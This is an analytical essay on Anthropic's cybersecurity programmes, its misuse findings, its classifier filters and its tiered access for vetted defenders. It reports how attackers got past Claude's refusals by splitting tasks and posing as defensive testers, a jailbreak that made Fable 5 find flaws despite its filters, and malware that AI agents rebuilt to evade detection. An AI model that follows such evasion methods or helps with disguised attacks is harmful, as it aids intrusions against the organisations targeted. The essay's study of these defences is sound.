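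Anthropic's main reply is that small businesses run software made by its partners, so fixes to that software protect them too. It estimates that a major attack on most of the partners who joined in June could affect more than 100 million people. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that Anthropic has also offered models and technical support to more than half of US states. The wide reach of the partners' software is a good reason to start with its makers, but fixing it doesn't help a small business that wrote its own website or has nobody to install updates. Anthropic accepts that about 200 organisations aren't enough. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

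There is more evidence for the complaint that maintainers are swamped. By May, some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic had people check reports before sending them, partly to spare maintainers the work, but those checks also became a bottleneck. OSS Scanner skips them and leaves the checking to the project.

How much work this creates depends on how good the reports are. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers reviewed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. An engineer at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit.

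The results were worse for curl, whose maintainers decided that 19 of the scanner's 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. This may be because curl is already so well checked that few serious flaws remain, or because its maintainers are stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic admits that the reports can overstate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

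OSS Scanner is at least voluntary, and Anthropic recommends it only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That keeps it from burdening the most overworked maintainers, but they also don't get its help. They would probably benefit more from people, or from models good enough to write patches they can trust.

Finally, some see the warnings as marketing. *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate*, a blog post from the security company Ontinue, argues that calling a model dangerous also tells customers it is powerful. Anthropic does benefit from this. Credits introduce organisations to a product they may later pay for, and Anthropic set a price for continued use of Mythos Preview when it launched Glasswing.

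But a warning can be true even if it is also good publicity. Mozilla's fixes are real whatever Anthropic's motives were, and outside testers confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation. The publicity may also have helped defenders, since Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many other organisations to scan their code with public models. The criticism is a better reason to doubt the large totals in the announcements, such as the ten thousand flaws found, because the number of flaws fixed matters more.

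### When a patch isn't enough

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a kind of weakness that ordinary patching can't fix. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency had urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods for protecting data that are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists a joint statement on the transition, dated the same day.

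Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) gave part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies said the weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics" and had always existed. Neither company considered them an immediate threat to the public.

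An ordinary patch corrects a programmer's mistake, but these weaknesses are in the cryptographic method itself, so even a program that follows it perfectly can be vulnerable. The remedy is to replace the method with one of the new US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. That is usually more work than installing a patch, because two computers can communicate securely only if both support the new method. If a weakness lets someone read encrypted messages, replacing the method can't protect messages they have already copied.

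The companies also handled these findings differently from Glasswing's. For Glasswing, Anthropic sends maintainers detailed reports because they need to know where a flaw is to fix it. Organisations can switch to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old methods, so Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They gave most defenders a warning and some time, but not the capability that found the problem.

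Nobody knows how much time that is. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could do the same, and according to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Even these two companies, which are among the best informed, could take almost seven months to finish, about as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up in cybersecurity.

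## How much misuse risk Anthropic accepts, and how it limits it

A head start helps defenders much less if attackers can use the same models. Anthropic's fourth premise is that developers can keep misuse low enough while defenders catch up.

### Why Anthropic keeps building these models

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state, succeeded in a few cases.

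People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers split it into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude made some mistakes, such as inventing login details, and Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

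Anthropic then asked why it should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Its own investigators had relied on Claude to work through the data from the attack.

That is a good reason to build a capable model and give it to security teams, but not to give every customer the same abilities, as Anthropic did in 2025. The restrictions since April 2026 fit the argument better. Even so, Anthropic accepts the risk largely on other people's behalf, because when attackers misuse Claude, most of the harm falls on the organisations they break into, which may never have been Anthropic's customers.

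In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). "We need to slow down," he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 two months later. It has not stopped on its own, presumably because it expects other companies to build similar models anyway. Kanchwala's *'Biological Risks May Soon Follow'* reports that Amodei has called for binding regulation and mandatory safety testing. These would apply to competitors too.

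Testing carries some risk of its own. In a few cases, Anthropic's own cyber tests reached real systems outside the company.

### The misuse Anthropic has caught

Anthropic had reported a serious case before the espionage campaign. In August 2025, it said a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. People directed that operation closely, whereas the spies left Claude to do most of the work.

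Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The holders of 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already broken into, which takes more skill and was more common among the most dangerous users.

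Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) acknowledge in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that better detection may explain part of the rise. The ratings also depend on Anthropic's classifiers and on Claude's judgement of each user's skill, so they are only a rough guide to how dangerous the attackers were.

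Banned accounts aren't a measure of total misuse, because they include only the misuse that Anthropic caught. The 832 were a subset of banned accounts, chosen because investigators knew enough about them. If there were equal numbers of careless and careful attackers, and Anthropic caught 90% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones, nine in ten banned accounts would belong to careless attackers. The study would then greatly understate how capable attackers were. The 6.5% may therefore leave out some of the attackers who move through networks.

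Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more alarming cases, though Anthropic chose them because they were notable rather than typical. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt the malware when it was detected. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

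None of the cyber cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The only misuse of these models in the report was illicit distillation, training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the restrictions work, because the cases run only to August 2026, when Fable 5 had been public for about two months, and include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

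The same cases show how much harm attackers can do with ordinary models. Criminals using Claude stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic argues that AI's ability to speed up every stage of an attack is more dangerous than its ability to write new exploits. If so, restricting the best exploit-writing models leaves much of the risk in place.

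Bans also work poorly against attackers who use somebody else's account. One activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. A separate group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it.

### Filters on public models

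Anthropic limits misuse of its public models mainly with a cyber classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The company also trains the main model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. The classifier matters more now that a public model, Opus 5.5, matches Mythos 5.1.

A classifier can't determine a user's intentions, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. If someone finds a way to get slightly past the classifier, they are more likely to get something harmless from the margin than a working attack. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

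Anthropic has blocked different security requests on different models. In June 2026, Fable 5's filters treated a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked it. The filters on Opus 5, released the next month, allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually sell software. They also blocked penetration testing and writing exploits.

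Having a program's source code is a reasonable proxy for owning the program, since a company normally has the source code of its own software and an outsider often doesn't. But anyone, including attackers, can read open-source code, and honest researchers also check compiled products they didn't write.

By October, the public models' filters blocked "most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page says users could still review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. The filters might interrupt them if they analysed malware or tried to confirm that an exploit worked.

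Some users will get past the filters, using techniques called jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that complete resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer yet. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful skills, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

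Anthropic's confidence in its filters grew quickly. When it announced the expansion of Project Glasswing in June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a wider release of such models, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before, and the outside testing supports its decision. But it had little time to learn how well the filters would work against real attackers.

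### Access for vetted users

Security professionals whose work the filters block can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, or CVP. It began with one level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's current *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out the rules.

| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Limit on users |
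| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public models | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | None |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Also analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team | Penetration testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams | Also authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | 75 per organisation |
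| Specialized | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Also attack tests on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | 25 per organisation |

Suppose the online pharmacy wants to check its order page for flaws. One of its programmers can give a public model the source code, and the model may find the missing check and write a patch. If the programmer asks the model to prove the flaw by retrieving another customer's order, the filter may block the request. With Defense access, the pharmacy's security staff can confirm the flaw on their own system.

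Testing how far a thief could get from there requires Red Team access. If the pharmacy hires an outside firm, the firm has to join the programme and get separate approval to work for clients. The pharmacy wouldn't qualify for Specialized access, but a team authorised to test a power grid might. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense access needs a paid account, government ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team applicants must show evidence such as professional certifications and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

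These rules open Mythos models to far more people than the selected organisations that had them in April. They also make Anthropic more dependent on telling honest applicants from dishonest ones, and a good record isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers who have reported vulnerabilities before can apply for Defense access, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But in one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker claimed to have earned legitimate rewards for reporting flaws to two companies while also extorting them. Anthropic therefore keeps monitoring members after admitting them and, by default, requires them to let it store their data.

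### When the US government disagreed

The US government judged the risk differently. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could jailbreak the models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

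Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak hadn't given anyone any of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

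Most of these details come from Anthropic, which said the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The dispute seems to have been about what counts as a failure. The government acted because someone had got past the filters, while Anthropic asked whether this gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's standard is a better measure of the harm one jailbreak adds. But if every developer used it, each could justify a release by pointing to the others, and the total risk could keep rising.

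On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government early access to major new models for testing. Bove points out that the company was preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid a long dispute.

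The new classifier also hindered defenders and ordinary programmers. Anthropic had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which is what many defenders want from it. The company admitted that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. Under the draft, severity depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion would make Anthropic's position in the June dispute part of the shared standard.

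### Objections to the filters and the vetting

Many users have complained that Fable's filters are too broad. Anthropic accepts that the filters block harmless work, and says this is a necessary tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available. It sends security professionals to the CVP, but the filters may still block work that an approved member's tier allows.

Joining also means accepting closer monitoring, a trade-off that LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) highlights. The monitoring could be awkward for penetration testers, who handle their clients' secrets. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the stored data on cloud systems they control.

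A more basic objection is that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic can refuse or withdraw access at its discretion. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and it considers the laws of the country where an applicant operates. These considerations are sensible, but they give Anthropic, and in the top tier also the US government, influence over how well other countries can test their power grids.

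Anthropic replies that governments should make the rules. During the June dispute, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and it later called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. This answers the objection in principle, but Anthropic still makes most of the decisions in the meantime.

Vetting also adds to the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, because Anthropic sells approved defenders access to the models it calls dangerous. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview, Amodei has said that delaying Mythos's release lost the company business. That suggests the caution was more than a sales tactic, though a reputation for caution could still win customers later.

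Anthropic can do least about the objection that its filters work only on its own models. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try a rival's model, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Free software already reproduces much of the set-up that the 2025 spies built around Claude. A common standard could help with rivals that agree to follow it, but not with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. At best, Anthropic's limits delay attackers until open-weight models catch up with Claude.
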